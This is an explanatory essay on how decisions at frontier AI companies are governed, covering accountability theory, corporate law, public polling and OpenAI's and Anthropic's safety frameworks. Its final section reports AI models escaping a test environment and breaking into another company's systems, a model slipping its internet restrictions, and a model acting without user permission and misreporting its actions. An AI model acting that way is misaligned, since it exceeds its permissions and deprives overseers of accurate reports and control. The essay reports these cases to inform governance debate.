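# Democratic accountability for decisions made inside frontier AI companies

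## What accountability means and which company decisions are at issue

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are known as frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives and boards decide what to build, how much risk to accept and when to let others use the result, and those decisions affect people who hold no shares in the company and may never have used its products. Democratic accountability means that whoever makes such a decision must explain it to a body that acts for the public and can do something about it. How accountable these decision-makers are today depends on company law, on new and patchy AI statutes, and on how much outsiders can find out.

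### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountable" is mostly a compliment. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this sense accountability as a virtue in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can hold another to account. His earlier article on European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines the mechanism as a three-stage relation between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers.

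The actor must first tell the forum what it did, by what procedure, with what outcome and, if something went wrong, why. The forum can then question the actor about the conduct or about whether the information is adequate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, prosecution, forced resignation or bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose these. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually has to leave the remedy to parliament. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information.

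This narrow definition excludes much that companies describe as accountability. A developer that publishes a long report on a new model is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body can question it about the report and it can face consequences as a result. Consultation does not count either, because the people consulted give their views beforehand and do not judge what the company does. However, Bovens allows the obligation to explain to be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so an AI company's commitment is not excluded merely because it is voluntary.

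Accountability in this sense comes after a decision. Authorisation is permission that someone must obtain before carrying out a decision, and Bovens would class it under control, a wider category that includes orders, directives and financial incentives. The difference matters most when a decision is hard to undo. If a company lets anyone download a model, a regulator that condemns the release a year later cannot recall the copies. The distinction is less clear in practice, because actors who expect a hostile verdict adjust their plans in advance, and some parliaments make ministers justify a negotiating position before they leave for Brussels. Stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a deployment or a release, can be used beforehand to refuse permission or afterwards to order a product off the market.

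### When a forum is democratic

In a parliamentary democracy, Bovens writes, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and agencies. Each group is accountable to the one that delegated power to it, and voters can remove the representatives they chose. Regulators and auditors are often outside this direct chain of delegation, but they draw their authority from reporting to a minister or to parliament. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability.

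A private company is outside this chain because voters never delegated anything to it. A forum for its decisions is therefore democratic if it answers to the people those decisions affect or to their elected representatives. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) calls the affected people public stakeholders: individuals and groups outside an AI firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in their deployment. For a general-purpose model, this group is very large and changes as new uses appear.

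Companies have tried to involve some of these people. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research on democratic processes for governing AI. Cohen and Suzor do not dismiss such exercises but observe that the company still chooses the questions and decides which recommendations are feasible. They argue for contestability, the practical ability of outsiders to challenge a decision. This requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the company alone. Under Bovens's definition, the company-run exercises are participation rather than accountability, because members of a citizens' assembly cannot summon the chief executive.

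### How a US company is governed

Companies have a working form of accountability in which investors are the forum. In a typical US corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Delaware law is the usual reference because so many large companies incorporate there. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, requires the board to manage the business or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders do not run the company, although it is natural to think of them as its owners. Open Casebook, a legal teaching text, emphasizes this and adds that every US state has an equivalent rule.

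Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, but courts enforce those duties lightly. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, presents the business judgment rule as the centrepiece of Delaware corporate law. Under this rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. Courts usually step in over a lack of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter may free directors from personal liability for damages for breaching the duty of care. A board that approved a risky training run after reading the relevant material and asking sensible questions would have little to fear from a shareholder's lawsuit.

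The duty of loyalty bars directors from causing the company to break the law for profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that executives follow them. This is particularly useful to legislators because once a statute forbids something, obeying the statute becomes part of the directors' duty to the company.

Several variations on this pattern matter for AI. One is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in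 Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The PBC form therefore gives directors more freedom, but it leaves outsiders with almost nothing to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. The company must report on its mission to its stockholders at least every two years, but it has to report to the public only if its charter or bylaws require that.

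Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion of stock. Even if they sue, the law treats a director's balancing decision as proper if it was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026, in a case summarised by Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm. The board of a student lender had approved a deal that raised two creditors' stake from 25% to nearly 85%, and the court held that directors of a PBC need not maximise stockholder value even when control changes hands. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports wider doubt among scholars that the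 PBC statutes can hold directors to account if they favour investors at everyone else's expense. Some call the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider interests beyond those of stockholders.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group can elect most of the directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the voting power with 14% of the economic interest, according to NorthStar Asset Management (2026), a shareholder campaigning for one vote per share. Zuckerberg is also chief executive, so he can replace the board he answers to. OpenAI and Anthropic have altered the chain of accountability in another way, by giving a foundation and a trust, respectively, the power to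 choose directors whose role is to protect the company's stated purpose.

### The decisions, and what an outsider can see

Frontier AI companies repeatedly make seven kinds of decision, roughly in this order: research priorities and the computing budget, training, internal deployment, safeguards, release, access for particular customers, and the response to incidents. These decisions overlap. For example, a company may use an internally deployed model to write the training code for its successor.

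The earliest decisions are the hardest for outsiders to see. A company may announce a data centre or a funding round, but it seldom says how it divides its computing power between products and research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report the share of internal inference (computing spent on running models rather than training them) that goes to internally deployed models, because a rise in that share would indicate how fast a company is automating its own research. They concede that the figure could expose a company's strategy or alert competitors to a new training run well before any release. Outsiders learn of a training run mostly from what the company chooses to say, often afterwards and in passing. OpenAI, for example, mentioned that its researchers had used Codex, its coding tool,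 to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe how a developer has used the model, including in building other models. As Charnock and colleagues point out, neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose or make public, so outsiders typically know that internal use happens but little about its extent. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's own development, and that those using a preview version had become on average four times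 as productive. Outsiders know even less about how companies approve internal deployments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about public releases, while little is known outside them about the factors and protocols behind internal ones. It cites researchers who suspect that internal governance for these decisions may be largely absent.

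Anyone can read a developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which tests and protections, but only a few invited testers can examine whether the protections work. One researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found other vulnerabilities in safety filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had opened to them, and the companies strengthened their filters as a result. These tests were real checks, but each took place at the company's invitation.

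Release is the only decision that everyone sees, normally on the day it takes effect. The company usually publishes a system card with the model, which reports test results and known risks. Outsiders can check parts of the card by using the model, but by then the decision has been made. A company can also restrict access by releasing a model in stages or only to selected customers. The public may hear that some customers have special access, but it rarely sees the contract, the reasons for choosing one customer over another, or any safeguards relaxed for that customer.

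Incidents inside a company normally come to light when the company reports them, which it can do only if it noticed them. SB 53 introduced the first mandatory incident reports for frontier models. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the law covers reporting but confers no authority over deployment.

### Applying the test

Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, used Bovens's conditions to rate arrangements that already exist. Accountability is one of six dimensions in the paper. The others are legitimacy, corrigibility (whether anyone outside can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the lowest level that works) and institutional resilience. Each arrangement receives one of four ratings on each dimension. For accountability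 the scale works as follows:

- Strong: the forum gets information, can demand justification and can impose consequences; it is independent and has demonstrably enforced its judgements.
- Adequate: all three conditions are present, with limited gaps in scope or capacity.
- Strained: at least one condition is substantially impaired, for instance because information depends on self-reporting.
- Failing: at least one condition is absent.

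The worked example is the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The forum gets information from pre-market review and a database of adverse events. Debate takes place through advisory committees, congressional hearings and manufacturers' reporting duties. The agency can impose consequences by ordering recalls, requiring new labels, withdrawing authorisation and seeking civil penalties. Rost rates this as strong but grants that another analyst might call it adequate, because the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' reports once a device is on sale.

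The table sets the accountability ratings beside those for corrigibility, the dimension closest to stop authority.

| Arrangement | Accountability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Adequate |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Strong | Strained |
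| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained |

The bottom row covers companies' pledges at the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rost finds that none of Bovens's conditions is met there. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways some observers saw as weakening it, no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose a penalty. The commitments also fail on legitimacy, non-domination and resilience, so they perform worst of the six.

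The bottom row rates only the voluntary commitments, so it leaves out any accountability that statutes, courts and investors add. The British institute is rated "adequate" largely because it publishes reports and answers to Parliament, so that rating is little guide to whether developers answer to the institute. Its corrigibility is rated "failing" because it cannot block a release or compel a company to disclose anything. The voluntary commitments avoid "failing" on corrigibility only because Rost gives companies credit for correcting themselves. Rost allows that a reviewer could reasonably choose "failing", and that is the better rating for anyone asking who outside the company can stop a release. The FDA's high score owes much to pre-market review, which is as much authorisation as accountability.

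Across all six arrangements, legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which seemed to respond to good institutional design. Rost also argues that disclosure is no longer enough at the frontier, either because a model can detect a test and behave differently, or because the company sets the standard, runs the evaluation and interprets the result. The paper offers all this as hypotheses. One analyst devised the framework and assigned every rating, and independent raters have not yet repeated the exercise. Six cases also cannot show whether powerful AI makes oversight fail or whether the most powerful systems merely happen to have the weakest institutions around them. Rost accepts that without the voluntary commitments, too little of the apparent trend remains to support even a hypothesis.

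## Arguments for and against public authority over these decisions

Most companies decide what to make and sell without asking the public, and few people object. Anyone who wants public authority over frontier AI companies therefore needs a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary businesses too. Political philosophers offer several, but if stated broadly, they would also justify public authority over ordinary businesses.

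### Having a say in what affects you

The most familiar argument uses what theorists call the all-affected principle:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Decisions to train, safeguard and release frontier models affect the interests of almost everyone.
3. Almost everyone should therefore have a say in those decisions.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin found a circularity in the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let anyone download a model. The people affected would include victims of criminals who misuse the model if the company releases it, and researchers who would have put it to good use if it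 doesn't. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any option might affect, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. He accepts that this is impractical and considers substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick attacked the premise that being greatly affected by a decision entitles people to a vote on it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Private products raise the same difficulty, since smartphones changed almost everyone's life without any electorate approving them.

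The best reply is to narrow the principle to serious effects on interests that people have a right to protect. A rival that loses customers to a better model has no valid complaint, but a hospital does if an AI agent steals its patients' records. The comparison with other products is also weaker than it seems, because legislatures authorise the safety standards that a car must meet before anyone can sell it, even though nobody votes on the particular car. The narrowed argument supports public authority over risks to third parties and leaves prices and features to the company.

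### Power that depends on goodwill

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) supplies an argument for checks on power that applies even if nobody is harmed. Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave is therefore dominated even if a kind master never interferes. If unchecked power of this sort is wrong even when its holder behaves well, and frontier AI developers have it, then somebody must be able to check them.

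Whether developers have such power is less clear. People who dislike a chatbot can ignore it, and Pettit does not count accidents as interference. They most plausibly have it where people depend on a model that the company can alter or withdraw, or cannot avoid one because an employer or government uses it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses such a case, in which Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude and ruled out its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company but objects that the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. The same reasoning applies to governments, so it favours public authority only where courts, elections or other checks constrain whoever exercises it.

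A related argument is that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent wrongs them, even if the harm never happens. Developers impose such a risk, so they need consent. Some of the evidence that they impose it comes from their own leaders. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, observe that the companies are pressing ahead while their leaders, particularly at Anthropic, warn of possible catastrophe.

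If people had to consent individually to every risk that others impose on them, driving would be banned, because drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Societies instead use collective rules such as speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance. A legislature can similarly decide on behalf of the people an AI model puts at risk, although a national legislature represents only its own citizens. Withholding a model can also harm people without their consent, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug it helped to discover. The principle of consent therefore supports a public decision about the risk, but does not settle what that decision should be.

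### Reasons, published rules and authorisation

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed the decision within days. Soon afterwards, Landemore and Tasioulas argued in *We need to democratize AI* that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. They add that decision-makers should at least give reasons for their decisions. Four board members had decided the future of a company that matters to everyone, and their only explanation was that Altman had not been candid enough. Landemore and Tasioulas also distrust slow state bureaucracies, and favour citizens' assemblies.

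Their demand for reasons is more convincing than their explanation of why the board lost. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the support of investors and of employees, most of whom threatened to leave. A board with a better claim to represent humanity would have faced the same threat, though a full explanation might have persuaded some employees.

A company that explains its rules may still lack the authority to set them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that sets out and explains at length the values it wants Claude to have. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated corporate document of its kind, but argues that it cannot confer authority, because rules that govern people need those people's authorisation and publishing the rules does not obtain it. A defender might say that someone has to decide, and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully.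 Abiri replies that this confuses transparency with legitimacy. The document places Anthropic above the businesses and users that give Claude instructions. It also does not cover every model, since Anthropic confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

Abiri argues that the public could do better, citing the 2023 exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for Claude. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and placed more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Researchers trained one model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's set showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

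This shows that public drafting is feasible, but not that the public and the company disagree about half the rules, because two lists can differ without conflicting. And 1,000 Americans cannot authorise anything for users in dozens of other countries. Abiri does not specify which institution could. Even a constitution with full democratic backing would govern only how a model behaves, and the company would still decide when to train and release it.

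### Objections and replies

Defenders of the market say that public authority is unnecessary because customers can leave a company whose decisions they dislike, rivals compete for them, and recklessness costs money. That may protect the company's customers, but if an AI agent breaks into a bank, the bank's customers may have bought nothing from the agent's developer and so have no business to withdraw. Competition can also weaken restraint. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) defends private development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. But he concedes that if one company gives up a profitable product because it is harmful, another may sell it instead.

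Another objection is that experts should make these decisions because the public lacks the expertise. Few voters can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But deciding whether to release a model requires both a technical estimate of the danger and a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and for whose benefit. Knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority over that judgement. Governments can delegate the technical estimate to a specialist agency, and the experts need not work for the company that profits from the release. In a poll for Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. The objection still has some practical force, because an agency that cannot see a company's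 evidence will judge badly.

The fear that an elected government will abuse its control deserves more weight. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate propaganda, policing and military work, which might help a small group seize power. Secrecy would make this harder to prevent. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew the atomic bomb programme existed, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death. The reply is that a government can have the power to stop a release without the power to use the model. Authority only to stop releases, with published reasons and a right of appeal to a court, would give officials much less power to abuse than ownership would. They could still threaten to block a release to extract favours, so the requirement to publish reasons and the right of appeal matter as much as the power itself.

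A final objection is that public review takes time, which a less accountable state (usually China) will use to take the lead, and that this would be worse for everyone. President Trump has resisted a slowdown on similar grounds. How much this matters depends on the length of the review and the size of the lead. A two-week check would use up little of a lead of several months, whereas a two-year licensing process could lose it. The objection also depends on American companies being accountable themselves, which is the point in dispute. Most Americans do not put the race first. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

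### Bostrom's alternative: shareholders under ordinary law

Bostrom proposes a way to spread influence without nationalisation. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares widely, including to foreign citizens and governments. The host government would set safety rules, and could block unsafe products or halt work on more advanced models until the company complied. It would also promise not to confiscate the company or tax it punitively. Bostrom expects long-established property law to hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose, and thinks that foreign powers with a stake would have less reason to race or commit sabotage. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the model and, in a later version, calls it "basically the status quo", or an ideal that the status quo partly approximates.

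The argument about fairness compares shareholding with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom puts the coefficient for global stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing. Shareholding is therefore less unequal by this measure.

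The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it measures who owns shares, but control depends on votes. In Bostrom's own illustration, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000, and Zuckerberg controls Meta with a small minority of the economic interest. Second, people in poor countries would have very little influence. Bostrom admits this, but answers that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

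Bostrom compares his model with public ownership. The companies in it would already be subject to a public veto, so the model is not an alternative to public authority over dangerous decisions. The government would even be more closely involved than usual, because ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. Bostrom suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. This oversight is in some tension with the protections for investors, because spreading data centres across several countries would make them harder to confiscate but would also make a lawful order to shut them down harder to enforce.

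### What company leaders and voters say

Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", TechRadar reported. Altman opposes government regulation of AI and criticises people who would give up a lot of liberty for safety. In his view, society and AI evolve together, and the public exerts control by using the technology. That gives the public some influence but does not make the company accountable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that no one had elected him or Altman, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions.

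*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that the two executives published in late 2024. The essays differ in style, but both treat AGI as inevitable and imply that the writer's own company is indispensable to making it go well. Barkett worries that this helps give the companies authority over the future without formal democratic accountability. A close reading of two essays cannot show whether readers accept that authority, and the polls suggest that many do not.

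The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), conducted October 7–15, asked 1,000 likely Georgia voters whether the US government should do more to regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten chose the government, including 61% of Republicans. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a national poll of registered voters, completed on October 5, in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Days earlier, six leading companies had agreed with Trump on voluntary safety principles, with no stated consequences for breaking them.

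Poll answers about who should control AI depend heavily on the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties preferred to have the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, decide AI's future. But few people would side with billionaires on any subject, and the poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

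The preference for government is less clear when pollsters name particular institutions. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports a survey from December 12–15, 2025, that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. Of these, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Public bodies together drew 61%, but none individually drew more than the industry. In a May 15–18 survey of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility and 51% said the federal government should.

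In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of US adults on February 17–23, 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Many Americans thus want more regulation from a government that they doubt can do it well. "More regulation" could also mean anything from requiring companies to publish test results to licensing every release, so majority support for it does not amount to support for a public veto.

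### Sharing profits without sharing control

Some companies have offered the public money instead. Shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. VandeHei and Allen calculate that this stake would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay returns to citizens. His plan would probably need approval from Congress. Elon Musk has promised every American child a share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company.

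A share can carry a right to profits, a right to vote, or both. Even with full voting rights, a 5% holder cannot normally elect a director if the other shareholders disagree. The holder would also have no right to approve a training run or delay a release, because the board runs the company. Millions of children with one share each would also find it hard to act together.

In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. With that stake, the fund could come close to choosing the board if its shares carried ordinary votes and no other class carried more. The fund's managers would then need to be accountable to the public. A government that depended on the dividends would also have a financial reason to allow a profitable release.

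## How training, safety and release decisions are made inside the companies

Executives and staff make the decisions about each model, working under safety frameworks that their own companies write. A public fund that held part of a company's stock would still have no say in those decisions. OpenAI has published a detailed account of who makes which decisions, and it stopped some of its own work in August and September 2026.

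### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

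Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, was the first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and confirmed it on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

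Software does most of the monitoring while a model is training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced in August. Classifiers inspect the activity of models that use tools and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a serious security breach, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Staff well below the chief executive can therefore stop a run, but the framework has no rule about who may restart one.

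Internal deployment comes next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move. It is less clear about who conducts the review, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group. This stage matters because internal use can expose new dangers. In July, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model built for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

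Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to see what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a second report describes the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions.

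At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so an adviser who objects too often might not be reappointed. The chief executive can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The heads of ethics and of safety systems had both left by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

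The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and an agreement with California's attorney general also lets it halt a release. But the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee before releasing a model.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to give the public one, so outsiders might never learn if the chief executive overruled the group.

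### The other developers

The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before acting on a decision to release a model, they had to tell the board and the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not readily tell from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. The board could presumably overrule the executives anyway, because Delaware law puts it in charge of the business, but that power is of little use if nobody has to tell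 the board about a decision in time.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a governance body inside the company must find its safety case adequate before general release. This requirement does not identify an officer whom outsiders could hold responsible for the decision.

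Meta and xAI also set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks. xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most developers do. An outsider may find a score easier to check than a committee's judgement, but xAI chooses both the benchmark and the pass mark. In remarks reported by Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of internal risk reviews, external audits and oversight by company boards. Meta's own board answers to Zuckerberg because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

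### Rules that the companies can rewrite

The advisory group recommends changes to OpenAI's framework and the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with model releases. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company's lawyers oversee changes to this document and present important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish what it changed and why, so the public may learn of a new rule a month after it takes effect.

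OpenAI also has discretion under the rules as written. It may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI also has discretion over Critical models. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it decides whether a model has reached Critical and writes the standard that ends the halt. Somebody has to write that standard, and nobody could have written a good one years before such a model existed, but the problem is that no outside body has to approve it.

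Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's reasoning that the world ends up less safe if one lab stops while others continue.

The argument works only if the company that stops is more careful than those that continue, and if none of them would follow its example. Anthropic may well be more careful, but any developer can say the same of itself, and if they all reason this way, none will stop. When a company promises to pause, outsiders also know in advance what it has committed to do and can object if it does something else. Otherwise, they have to rely on its judgement at the time.

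### OpenAI's pauses and the release it withheld

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Chief executive Sam Altman said that capabilities had begun to accelerate and that OpenAI had committed to step in when they outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

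Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, while OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold even after the two weeks. The company estimated that the extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The new procedures soon failed in part. On September 20 a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. A human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and OpenAI admitted that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The August rule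 probably applied to this alert, in which case staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted training on October 1 without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On November 9 it announced Control Room, a central system that lets a researcher or an automated monitor end a research job. Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that the system refuses all requests if it breaks down. Most of the delay in the September incident came before anybody gave the order to stop, so Control Room would have shortened the incident only slightly unless someone had also decided sooner.

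During the same pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra 6.1, a newer version it had planned to launch in October. The model had sometimes gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and had not always accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate, but Jain did not say in the statement who made it.

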